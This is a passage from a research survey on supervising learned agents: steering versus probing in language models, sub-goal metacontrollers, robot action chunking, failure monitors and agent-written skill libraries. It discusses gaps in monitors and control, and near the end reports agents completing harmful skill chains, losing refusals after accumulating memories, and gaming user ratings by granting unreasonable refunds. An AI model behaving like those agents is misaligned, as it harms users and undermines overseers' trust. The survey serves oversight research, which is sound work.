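Studies in 2026 found similar gaps in language models, although most examined something simpler than a sub-goal. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In one 28-layer model, probes read emotion best at the last layer. Adding a "joy" direction there raised the joy score of the model's writing by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55.

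The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report compares one layer with four. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, but with only 30 prompts even that result was barely distinguishable from no effect. The comparison across models is more informative. The best place to steer was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best place to read ranged from 29% to the end.

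*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) is closer to the supervision of agents because it concerns models that use tools. A linear probe's score stayed at about 0.96 (chance is 0.5) between layers 16 and 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, but the net gain from steering on validation cases rose from +13 at layer 16 to +46 at layer 20. The probe's score was therefore no help in choosing which layer to steer.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the activations predicted how firmly a model had settled on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But steering towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. No direction was already known to steer this model, so the steering method could not be checked, and another intervention might still work.

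Steering can also work when researchers can't read the answer from a model's activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found this in ten of 72 combinations of task and model, and found the reverse in only three. However, the study read activations by translating them directly into the model's vocabulary, and a probe trained for each task might have found more answers.

A supervisor can still use a signal that can be read from a model but not used to steer it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on medical questions. It instead used the signal to decide when the model should decline to answer. Similarly, an agent could stop and ask a person when a probe detects a doubtful sub-goal, even if nobody knows how to change that sub-goal by intervening inside the model.

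### A second network that finds the controllers

The controllers in the first experiments depended on labels, and someone had to activate them in the right order. Kobayashi and colleagues removed both requirements with a metacontroller, a second network attached to the middle of the frozen model. It represents each controller by a code z of only eight numbers, which a small decoder turns into the matrix U.

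At each step t, the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃. A switching signal β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the proposal to adopt:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

When β is 0, the old code stays in place and the model keeps pursuing the same sub-goal. When β is 1, the new code replaces the old one. Values in between blend the two. If a number in the old code is 2 and the matching number in the new code is −1, a β of 0.5 gives a blended value of 0.5, which may not correspond to any sub-goal.

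The metacontroller also learns from unlabeled recordings, by producing codes that help the frozen model predict the expert's actions. During this training, it is given the whole recording, including what the expert did later, because the first few steps may not reveal where the expert is going. With that much information, the metacontroller could simply pass on the right action at every step. A penalty, weighted by a number α, therefore discourages informative code proposals, which favors choosing a code once and keeping it until the sub-goal changes.

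β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to about 1 when the expert changed sub-goals, although nothing in the training explicitly required it to stay near 0 or 1. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division into segments "essentially perfect", even for the robot, whose movements have no obvious breaks.

This result depended on how the two networks were trained. If the base model kept learning alongside the metacontroller, most values of α produced a single switch at the start of the recording. When the base model was frozen first, the switches matched the sub-goals across a wide range of α. The metacontroller also needed cleaner demonstrations than the base model, which could learn from experts that sometimes acted at random.

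To find out what the codes did, the researchers ran the robot with randomly drawn codes and collected those that were active when it visited a particular colour. They then used these codes in new layouts. Switching to one at step 30 raised the rate at which the robot reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a transition that never occurred in training. The codes therefore kept some of their meaning in new situations, but the robot still usually missed the target. Random drawing is a crude way to find codes, so better-chosen ones might work more often.

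### Reinforcement learning over sub-goals

In the last set of experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 for completing a whole test task and 0 for anything less. Ordinary fine-tuning varies the trained model's individual actions and reinforces those that work, but at the start only about one attempt in a million succeeded. The learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for its batch, so a batch with no successes provides no learning signal.

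Kobayashi and colleagues' alternative, internal RL, applies reinforcement learning to the codes:

1. A small new policy reads the frozen model's activations and chooses a code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a controller, and the model acts under it for as many steps as β stays below a threshold.
3. When β crosses the threshold, the policy chooses another code.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the reward reinforces the policy's choices of codes.

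Each code works much like an option, with β as its stopping rule. This makes the search easier, as a simplified calculation shows. The grid-world test requires a particular sequence of six sub-goals, each one of four. If every code reliably led to its sub-goal, random choices would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, or about 240 times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did at first. The policy also makes about six decisions instead of up to 100, so it is easier to tell which ones led to success.

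The researchers compared internal RL with ordinary fine-tuning, two weakened versions of internal RL, and CompILE, a hierarchical method from 2019 that also learns from unlabelled demonstrations. Each unsuccessful method had a million attempts to learn.

| Method | What the policy chooses | Success on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Single actions | About one in a million at first, with no sustained improvement |
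| CompILE | Sub-routines learned from demonstrations | Stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL, base model not frozen | Codes | Stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL, new code at every step | Codes | Started higher than fine-tuning but failed to improve |
| Full internal RL | Codes held until β switches | High in both settings |

Kobayashi and colleagues plot the success rates as curves, each a median over 30 runs, and don't give final percentages in the text. The robot's scores are relative to an expert that completed the test task in only 70% of its attempts, so a perfect score would mean matching the expert. The gap between the methods is still far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers adapted CompILE to their own architecture, and they built the tasks from the kind of reusable parts that internal RL is designed to find. They advise caution about the size of the advantage for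 the same reason.

### What a supervisor could do with the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues aimed to make agents more capable. They did not test a safeguard, but they suggest that metacontrollers could help people interpret and control larger models. The implications for supervisors are inferences from the experiments.

A monitor could use the switching signal, β, to decide when to inspect the robot. An attempt can last 500 steps, with eight torques at each step, but the test task has only four sub-goals. Whenever β crossed the threshold, the monitor could pause the robot, check the next code against an approved list and refuse any code that wasn't on it. It could do this during the attempt, because β depends only on present and past activations. It would not need a probe, because the policy's choice is already a code.

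But a switch only marks where a segment begins. The robot could walk into something halfway through an approved segment, and the learned β doesn't limit how long a segment can last. A supervisor would still need a hand-written timeout and a way to interrupt the robot between switches.

The approved list is harder to provide. In a hand-written controller, the call to a routine might be "go to blue", but here it is eight unlabelled numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues could name the codes because they had designed the coloured cells and knew which one the robot was visiting. They also used their knowledge of the true sub-goals to check by hand which settings of α produced the right switches. The owner of a household robot has no list of true sub-goals to check against. If the metacontroller divided table-clearing into 12 segments, nobody could say in advance whether 12 was the right number or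 whether one segment combined "pick up the cup" with "push the plate aside".

One way to name a code is to run it in many situations and watch what happens. If the true success rates were 36% against 23%, a tester would need roughly 250 runs with the code and 250 without it to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Another way might be to generate descriptions automatically. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, train one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. This requires no labels, so it might suggest names for what changes at a switch. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a false description can still help with that, so the supervisor would have to test each suggested name by intervening.

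Even a complete list of names might not cover what the agent does later. The policy in internal RL chooses from a continuous space of codes, and its reward depends only on finishing the task. It could settle on a code between two named ones, or on one that finishes the task in a way nobody has seen. A monitor that rejected unfamiliar codes would prevent this, but would also stop the agent from finding useful new routines.

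Internal RL has one clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for correction. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so old tests may no longer apply. Internal RL changes only the small policy that picks the codes and leaves the base model, the decoder and the switching unit the same. Tests of a code therefore remain relevant after further training, at least in situations like those tested. If the agent picks a bad code, the supervisor can block that code without retraining anything.

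Steering has a more basic limit. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies a related method that adds directions, also found without labels, to the activations of frozen robot policies. The paper shows mathematically that such steering only shifts probability among movements the policy can already produce, so it can't give the robot a gentler grasp that the policy never learned. The same mathematics suggests that steering can make a dangerous movement rarer but can't reduce its probability to zero, so the robot would still need a hard limit on force.

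### From small models to language models

Kobayashi and colleagues' models had six or eight layers. Going by its listed dimensions, the grid-world model had about three million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The researchers propose testing the idea next on reasoning in language models, but no direct replication in such models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Several studies have tested separate parts of the idea.

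In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter language model ten learned, unlabelled "options" to choose from for each token (a word or piece of a word). When the best option was chosen every time, the model answered about 70% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with a peak of 51% for ordinary fine-tuning. The 70% is a ceiling, because a working system would have to choose options without knowing which was best. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy to imitate good choices and left reinforcement learning for later work. Each option lasts for only one token, so a supervisor would have one choice to inspect for every token.

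Other work looks for choices that last longer. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that a language model may mix several ways of solving a task, with "no separate variable for identifying or controlling the strategy" it uses. It proposes splitting the model into a router, which picks a strategy for each problem, and a generator, which writes the answer using that strategy. A person could inspect the router's choice before the answer began, but the router has no equivalent of β for changing strategy halfway through. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models such changes by treating written reasoning as a series of hidden states, each of which can last for several sentences.

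*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses which interpretable features to add to a language model's activations. Its choices are therefore easier to name than Kobayashi and colleagues' codes, but the policy makes a new choice at every token.

*Metacognitive Steering* (2026) applies this kind of control to Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, switching between internal interventions during long research tasks. Most earlier demonstrations used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The interventions have recognisable purposes, such as exploring alternatives or critically reassessing the work so far. A supervisor could follow these switches more easily than a series of eight-number codes, but "explore alternatives" describes how the model is working, not what it is trying to achieve.

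## Robots that execute learned movements without looking

Kobayashi and colleagues' simulated robot took in a new observation before every action, but many real robot arms don't. Their policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and the arm carries out the first part open-loop, before the policy uses new camera images. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems run open-loop for as long as half a second to a second.

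### How action chunking works

In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, a policy receives the two most recent camera frames and predicts the next 15 actions. The robot might execute six of them, discard the other nine, look again and predict another 15. The number of actions it executes between looks is called the execution horizon, and a horizon of 1 is closed-loop execution.

Developers usually train these robots by imitation, often on a few hundred demonstrations in which a person steers the robot's arm. Two methods published in 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularized chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before looking again, because it raised success rates. Success typically rises as the chunks get longer, peaks at a moderate length, and then falls as the robot reacts too late. The initial rise is odd because the best controllers in most other kinds of robot control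 look as often as they can.

The best horizon also depends on the task. In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every horizon from 1 to 50 steps on three simulated tasks. On the bell-pressing task, success peaked at about 6 steps, fell by nearly 40 percentage points at around 25, and peaked again at around 35. A horizon tuned on one task could easily be a bad choice for another.

### Why looking less often helps

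Robots execute movements in chunks partly for practical reasons. A large network takes time to compute, and a chunk keeps the arm moving in the meantime. Fewer joins between chunks also make the motion smoother. But chunking helps even in simulators, which can be paused while the network computes, so delay can't be the whole reason.

The usual explanation is compounding error. The policy has learned from situations that the demonstrator encountered. A small mistake takes the arm somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next prediction is a little worse, and so on. A 240-step task requires 240 decisions if the policy looks at every step, but only 30 with chunks of eight, so there are fewer chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks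 keep errors under control if the physical system is stable open-loop. Roughly, stability here means that each step multiplies a deviation by some factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, a 10-millimetre error shrinks to 4.3 millimetres after eight steps and 0.8 after 24, without the policy looking.

Zeng and colleagues put more weight on the demonstrator's memory. If the demonstrator pauses for 16 steps before closing the gripper, a policy whose input is two nearly identical frames can't distinguish two steps of waiting from fifteen. A policy that takes in new frames at every step may therefore keep waiting. If it instead predicts a chunk of 15 steps and executes most of them, the end of the pause may fall inside the chunk, in which case the long chunk substitutes for memory.

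To test this, the researchers trained policies on two sets of demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting a gear, and doing several jobs in a kitchen. One set came from people and the other from memoryless automated demonstrators, which chose each action using only information that the policy would also have. Policies trained on the human data did best at an intermediate horizon, while those trained on the automated data did best when they looked at every step, in all four tasks. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated table-leg demonstrator, longer horizons had an advantage again.

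The failures fit this account. Policies that had learned from people and took in a new observation at every step hovered over the table leg, repeatedly lining up without picking it up. In the kitchen, one policy approached a light switch, then veered towards a knob and collided.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly, using only the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless program did best with a horizon of 4, which supports the usual explanation when data is scarce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best horizon only slightly. In each of three rounds of correction, the researchers also found the moment each failed attempt went wrong and recorded 40 better continuations. These corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing errors, but they did not stop the endless realigning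 because the corrected movements still depended on a memory the policy lacked. A supervisor who corrects a robot by showing it the right movement may run into the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that long horizons still helped with a memoryless demonstrator on a tool-hanging task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause was a small training set or a demonstrator that succeeded only about 70% of the time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) supports the memory explanation but adds others. One is that predicting later actions from an earlier observation makes the policy less sensitive to errors it has made since then.

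### Giving the policy a memory

If chunks substitute for memory, a policy with more memory should need them less. Zeng and colleagues increased the number of frames the table-leg policy could see from 2 to as many as 20. The best horizon fell from 6 with 2 frames to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20. Given 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden pauses, the best long-memory policies looked at least every three steps and succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. In the other three simulated tasks, looking at every step was the best choice or close to it once the policy had enough memory.

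They also tested real two-armed robots on tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. These experiments used only human demonstrators and did not test a policy that looked at every step. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Task and frames remembered | Looks every 2 steps | Every 4 steps | Every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
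| Pill, 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill, 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper, 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper, 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper, 12 frames | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The best long-memory policy beat the best short-memory one by only three successes in 20 on the pill task and one in 20 on the paper task, which could be luck. The change in pattern is more convincing. With two frames, the robots did best when they looked least often, and with eight they did best when they looked most often. Twelve frames were worse than eight, probably because a policy with more input needs more training data.

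For a supervisor, this means that developers may be able to drop much of the open-loop execution in today's robots if they have enough demonstrations. Nie and colleagues also wrote a rule that needs no retraining. It checks the speed of the planned movement and makes the robot look again at the first pronounced slow point, since arms tend to slow down around a grasp or a release. On 50 simulated tasks, the rule raised average success to 64.2%, from 57.8% for the best of three fixed horizons. On real robots, success rose to 70.4%, from 50.7% when the robots executed whole chunks. The rule is ordinary code, so a person can read the condition that stops a learned movement.

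### Whether an error grows while the robot isn't looking

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that errors shrink during open-loop execution. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested that assumption on twelve simulated tasks, from lifting a block to opening kitchen drawers. At many thousands of moments, he altered one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error. He then replayed the remaining actions unchanged and measured how far the result drifted from the undisturbed run.

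He summarised the drift as a growth rate λ per step, so that after j steps an error is e^(λj) times its original size. Median rates over 24 steps were between 0.006 and 0.026, depending on the task. At a rate of 0.02, an error grows over 24 steps by a factor of e^0.48, or about 1.6. A gripper that starts 5 millimetres off would end up 8 millimetres off, which might not matter for a mug but would for a gear.

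Goyal called a state unstable if the fitted rate meant at least a doubling over the measured period, and stable if it meant at least a halving. The direction also had to be statistically clear. The example above would count as neither. The ranges below cover the different tasks and sources of movement.

| Period measured | Stable | Unstable | Too small or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 3–31% | 67–96% |
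| 8 steps | 0–7% | 40–85% | 14–54% |

Stable states are rare over either period. The share of unstable states depends heavily on the period because most of the growth comes early. If an error doubles in the first eight steps and then stops growing, a line fitted to those steps gives a growth rate of 0.087, just enough to count as unstable. A line fitted to all 24 steps gives about 0.02, which is too low. A constant growth rate is therefore a simplification, and a robot with short chunks may spend much of its time in the phase when errors grow fastest.

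Goyal repeated the test with the policy looking and replanning after every step. This often stopped the error from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable. He attributes this to training on ordinary demonstrations, which contain few examples of getting back on course. He suggests deliberately disturbing the robot during training and showing it how to recover.

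This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' results, because Goyal measured how far one small nudge spread, not whether the robot finished its task. But it means that closed-loop execution gives a robot the chance to correct an error without ensuring that it will.

A monitor might still detect when open-loop execution is riskiest. Using camera images and joint readings, a trained predictor distinguished unstable from stable states with scores mostly between 0.63 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. A robot could use such a predictor to look more often in unstable states, although Goyal did not test this.

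### Routines that report only when they fail

The same trade-off arises one level up, where a language model chooses sub-goals and routines carry them out. In Harness VLA, an earlier system, the language model is the planner and makes a separate call for every small step, such as finding an object, moving the arm or reading notes from previous runs. A vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written command into movements, handles difficult physical contact with objects. The planner averages 24.2 calls per task and must process everything so far again at each call. At October 2026 prices, that costs about $22 per task with GPT-6 Astra, so developers have a strong reason to use the planner less often.

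Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkAct*, found that only about a fifth of these calls moved the robot. Most of the others gathered information, often the same notes again. The researchers therefore turned the notes into two fixed routines before deployment, one for moving an object somewhere and one for operating something like a drawer or a tap. The planner identifies the target and launches a routine, which locates, grasps, lifts, carries and releases the object, with a check after each stage. The routine uses new observations as it runs, so it is not open-loop, but the planner receives no further information unless a stage fails.

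When that happens, the routine returns a typed exit, which is an error code naming the failed stage and the reason, together with a log and fresh images. For example:

- The gripper holds nothing after up to four attempts.
- The nearest object is more than 5 centimetres from the spot the planner pointed to.
- The object slipped out while the arm was carrying it.
- The robot released the object, but the cameras can't confirm that it is in the right place.
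- No routine covers this sub-goal.

In one simulated run, the robot had to put a can in a basket. The can slipped out on the way, and the routine returned the matching code. The planner used four calls to locate the can again and relaunched the routine, which completed the task. The run took eight calls and 22 seconds.

Xu and colleagues compared the two systems on simulated tasks with changed instructions or object positions, using the same planner and the same notes.

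| System | Planner | Success | Planner calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness VLA | Reasons before answering | 78.8% | 24.2 |
| ChunkAct | Reasons before answering | 83.8% | 8.3 |
| Harness VLA | Answers at once | 56.0% | 24.9 |
| ChunkAct | Answers at once | 80.0% | 6.6 |
| ChunkAct | None | 57.5% | 0 |

The saving in calls is large and clear, but the five-point gain in success is less certain. Harness VLA's scores on the eight groups of tasks are all exact multiples of ten, which would be unlikely if each came from 100 independent runs. As the last row shows, a script that simply launches the routines succeeds 57.5% of the time, and a planner that answers at once adds 22.5 points, mainly by recovering from failures.

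A typed exit is also much easier to act on than the numbers inside a network. A supervisor can count the exit codes, see that the robot keeps dropping things while carrying them, and work on the carrying stage. The order of the stages and the checks between them are code, even though the grasp is learned. Software agents similarly store their own routines as programs they can call again.

### What a failure-only report leaves out

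A routine that passes its own checks returns no error, even if it has done the wrong thing. Suppose the planner mistakes a sugar bowl for a dirty cup and points to it. All the checks pass, because the nearest object is within 5 centimetres of that spot, the gripper closes on something solid, and the object ends up in the sink. The checks establish that the robot moved the chosen object to the chosen place, not that either choice was right. They also would not detect that the arm had knocked over a glass on the way, unless someone had written a check for it. Run-time assurance in aircraft has the same limit.

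The problem would be worse in a real kitchen. Xu and colleagues tested their system in a simulator that detects when the task is complete. One of the typed exits means the robot has released the object at the target but the simulator has not registered success. A real kitchen doesn't provide that signal, so the same mistake would go unreported unless the cameras detected it.

The report also leaves out near misses. A grasp that works on the fourth attempt returns no error, just like one that works on the first. If a gripper pad were wearing out, the number of attempts would rise gradually for weeks before the planner received its first error code. Recording the number of attempts with each success would add almost no overhead.

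A supervisor can learn little from the reported failures alone. Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs, gets 100 wrong, and its checks catch 90 of those. The supervisor sees 90 error codes and 910 apparent successes, ten of which are false. Inspecting 50 of the apparent successes at random gives only a 43% chance of finding even one false success. To have a 90% chance, the supervisor would need to inspect about 190. This is tedious, but without an independent check it is the only way to estimate how many mistakes the robot's checks miss.

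### A detector that watches the planned movements

An independent monitor can look for problems that a routine's own checks miss. The detector in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the chunks that the policy produces, so it works even when the supervisor can't read the policy's activations. It takes two measurements each time a new chunk arrives.

The first is how much the policy's plan has changed. Successive chunks often cover some of the same future moments, and the detector averages the squared differences between the old and new plans for those moments. If the old chunk planned movements of 1 and 1 for the next two steps and the new one plans −1 and 1, the differences are 2 and 0, and the result is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. A policy that keeps reversing its planned movements, like the ones that hovered over the table leg, would keep scoring high.

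The other measurement is the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure. A small network combines both measurements with the elapsed time and a description of the task, and outputs a probability of failure. The detector raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that at most 15% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm.

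Huang and colleagues measured how well the detector could tell failing runs from successful ones using only the first quarter of each run. It averaged 75.8%, meaning that a randomly chosen failing run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about three times in four. That is early enough to be useful, but the detector is far from reliable at that point. The strongest competing detector, which uses the policy's activations, averaged 4.6 points lower, and the gap was 9 points on tasks that neither had been trained on.

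The results on a real robot were weak. The researchers recorded 24 attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton and ran the detectors on the recordings. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 correctly, 6 of 12 on one task and 5 of 12 on the other. The other detectors did worse, but either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct for at least 12 of the 24. The researchers had set the threshold on simulated runs of a different robot, so the 15% limit on false alarms no longer applied.

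Elapsed time can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Failed runs often continue until time runs out, whereas successful ones stop early, so a long run is probably a failing one. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes a case from *RESCUE* (2026) in which a program that only counted chunks separated failures from successes perfectly. When the comparison covered only the early part of each run, a more sophisticated monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. ActProbe's first-quarter test reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a quarter of a long failed run can contain more steps than a quarter of a short successful one.

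Other detectors read the policy's activations or try to predict what its movements will lead to. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes the first approach. In one comparison in the paper, a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the result of a proposed movement before the robot makes it. This is possible because a chunk sets out the next part of the movement in advance, and a monitor can read the chunk without a probe.

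### A detector that watches the space ahead of the arm

*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the chunk as a forecast, but to decide which parts of the camera image to check. Its monitor calculates the path the gripper is about to follow and marks it on the image from an overhead camera. It then predicts how each small patch of the image along that path should change as the robot moves. The monitor raises an alarm if a patch differs from the prediction for a sustained period and the robot's own motion doesn't explain the difference.

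The researchers tested the alarm on 400 short recordings of two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. The alarm went off in 97% of the recordings with a lasting obstruction in the arm's path. It raised false alarms in 5% of undisturbed recordings, 4% of those with clutter elsewhere on the table, and 7% of those in which a hand or towel briefly got in the way. A simpler version that responded to any unexpected change in the image raised false alarms in 97% of the recordings with brief interruptions.

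These rates are for short recordings, not whole jobs. If a job contained 20 periods of that length and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of undisturbed jobs would include at least one. The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring moments resemble each other, but a 5% rate could still mean frequent pauses.

In live tests with 20 disturbances, the monitor signalled correctly 18 times, the robot resumed correctly 18 times, and it completed 17 of the tasks. When a general vision-language model was the monitor, it signalled correctly 17 times, but the robot completed only three tasks. The model took almost three seconds to give each answer, and by then the arm had sometimes hit the obstacle. PATCH takes 18 milliseconds and runs 30 times a second, so it can stop an arm partway through a chunk, while ActProbe can raise an alarm only when a new chunk arrives. Zhou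 and colleagues do not report how long before contact their alarms came. The monitor can't respond instantly because it has to wait for a change to last.

PATCH also has a narrower scope than ActProbe. It can detect that something is blocking the arm, but not that the arm is doing the wrong job. A robot putting the sugar bowl in the sink would cause no alarm because its path would be clear. The method also needs a fixed, calibrated camera, so it suits a robot at a workbench better than one that moves around a house.

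### What a person can do with a warning

A person usually can't react within a chunk that lasts under a second, so the first response has to be automatic. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the arm stops and keeps hold of whatever it is carrying. If its gripper is free, it then tries to clear the obstruction; otherwise, the other arm tries. The system calls a person only if neither arm can help, and shows them which part of the scene caused the alarm. Once the obstruction is gone, the original policy continues from where it stopped. The researchers demonstrated recovery by the same arm and by the other arm, but not the call to a person.

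This order works well with a slow human supervisor, because holding a full cup still is safer than cutting the power, and the person can take a minute to decide. It wouldn't help if the arm were pressing a knife against something or holding a pan over a flame.

False alarms also determine how much attention a warning gets. Suppose 10 of 100 jobs fail, and a detector catches 7 of them but raises a false alarm in 15% of the other 90. The person overseeing the robot receives about 20 warnings, and only about a third are real. That may be acceptable if they can check by glancing at a camera, but if they have to walk to the kitchen, they may soon start to ignore the alarms.

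A correct warning is of little use if nothing the person does will help. "RESCUE" proposes testing the alarm and the response together. The test restores a simulated robot to the moment of the alarm, tries the available responses, and compares how much each one hinders finishing the task. An alarm raised when a cup is already falling would count as correct in an ordinary accuracy test but would get almost no credit in this one.

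Warnings can also help developers correct the policy later. A flagged recording shows roughly when an attempt began to go wrong, so a person can demonstrate a better continuation from that point, as Zeng and colleagues did by hand. Huang and colleagues used their detector in simulated training to cut short attempts that were almost certain to fail, and the policy reached the same success rate with about a third of the practice. This use carries less risk because a false alarm wastes only a practice run. But a policy that trains on flagged failures will get no corrections for the mistakes its detector misses.

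## Skill libraries that agents write for themselves

A language-model agent can save a procedure that worked, as code or plain-language instructions, and reuse it on later tasks. Developers call the saved procedure a skill. In ChunkAct, researchers compiled notes into routines before deployment, whereas these agents add to their libraries while they work. Because a skill is stored as code or text, a person can read this kind of learned sub-routine without a probe.

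Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, was an early example of an agent that builds its own skill library. It used a language model to write short JavaScript programs, ran them in the game and used any errors to improve them. It saved the programs that worked in a searchable library for later tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that Voyager and similar systems built skills only from successful attempts, which left the skills poorly prepared for failures. Voyager only added skills to its library, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, finds that many newer systems also merge and remove them.

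### From a finished task to a saved skill

In many systems of 2026, a skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a short description and step-by-step instructions, and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions, and loads the rest when it decides to use a skill. Li builds on the options of Sutton and colleagues, so a skill also has conditions for starting, a policy and conditions for stopping. An option's start set specifies for every state whether the option can start, but with a description such as "use this when a project is finished", the model must decide whether the project is finished.

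Suppose an office assistant has just closed a client's project. It copied the files to an archive, deleted the originals from a shared drive and emailed the client. A skill called "close a project" might then go through six stages, which Li illustrates with existing systems:

1. **Proposal.** A model reads the record of the task and writes up the steps worth keeping. In Trace2Skill, one model studies successful attempts while another studies failures and suggests corrections.
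2. **Testing.** The system checks the draft before admitting it. When researchers removed the checking model from CoEvoSkills, the pass rate on a benchmark fell from 71.1% to 41.1%.
3. **Storage.** The skill joins a list, a hierarchy or a graph of related skills. Some systems also record where it came from and which version it replaced, so that someone can undo the change.
4. **Retrieval.** The agent searches for a skill that fits its new task. In one experiment, selection accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.
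5. **Merging.** The system combines near-duplicates. Without periodic merging and removal, AutoRefine's library grew 4.5 times as large and its pass rate on travel-planning tasks fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.
6. **Retirement.** The system removes skills that fail or go unused. A system called PSN also keeps rewritten skills on trial, and restores the old version if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With only three tasks, one extra failure is enough.

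Even a carefully written skill may not help. In a test Li describes, 49 public skills raised the average pass rate on about 565 software tasks by only 1.2%. Thirty-nine of the skills did not improve results, and three made them worse. A supervisor therefore can't judge a skill by how often the agent uses it.

### Readable text with a learned interpreter

A skill is almost as easy to edit as a hand-written controller. The assistant's owner can change "delete the originals" to "move the originals to the recycling folder" without retraining anything, and compare the two versions line by line.

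But a learned model still interprets the text. It decides whether the project is finished, which files count as originals and whether to follow the instruction. A script inside the skill runs as written, but the model chooses when to run it and on what input.

The same skill can lead to different behaviour with different models. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, gave three Claude models access to the same kinds of skill pairs and asked them directly to carry out a harmful two-step task. Haiku 4.5 took at least the first step in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. A test of a skill therefore covers only the model used in the test, and upgrading the model can make the result out of date.

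The library can also change without anyone asking. If the system merges two skills overnight, the owner's correction may disappear in the new version. Someone who approved the "close a project" skill in March can't assume the agent still uses the same text in April.

### How experience can erode caution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful behaviour. The paper tests accumulated memories and self-written tools.

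In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and summarised strategies from its attempts. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights had not changed. This comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or other long technical text would have had a similar effect.

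In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had received good feedback but went against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the history. But the researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such misleading memories form.

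Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings.

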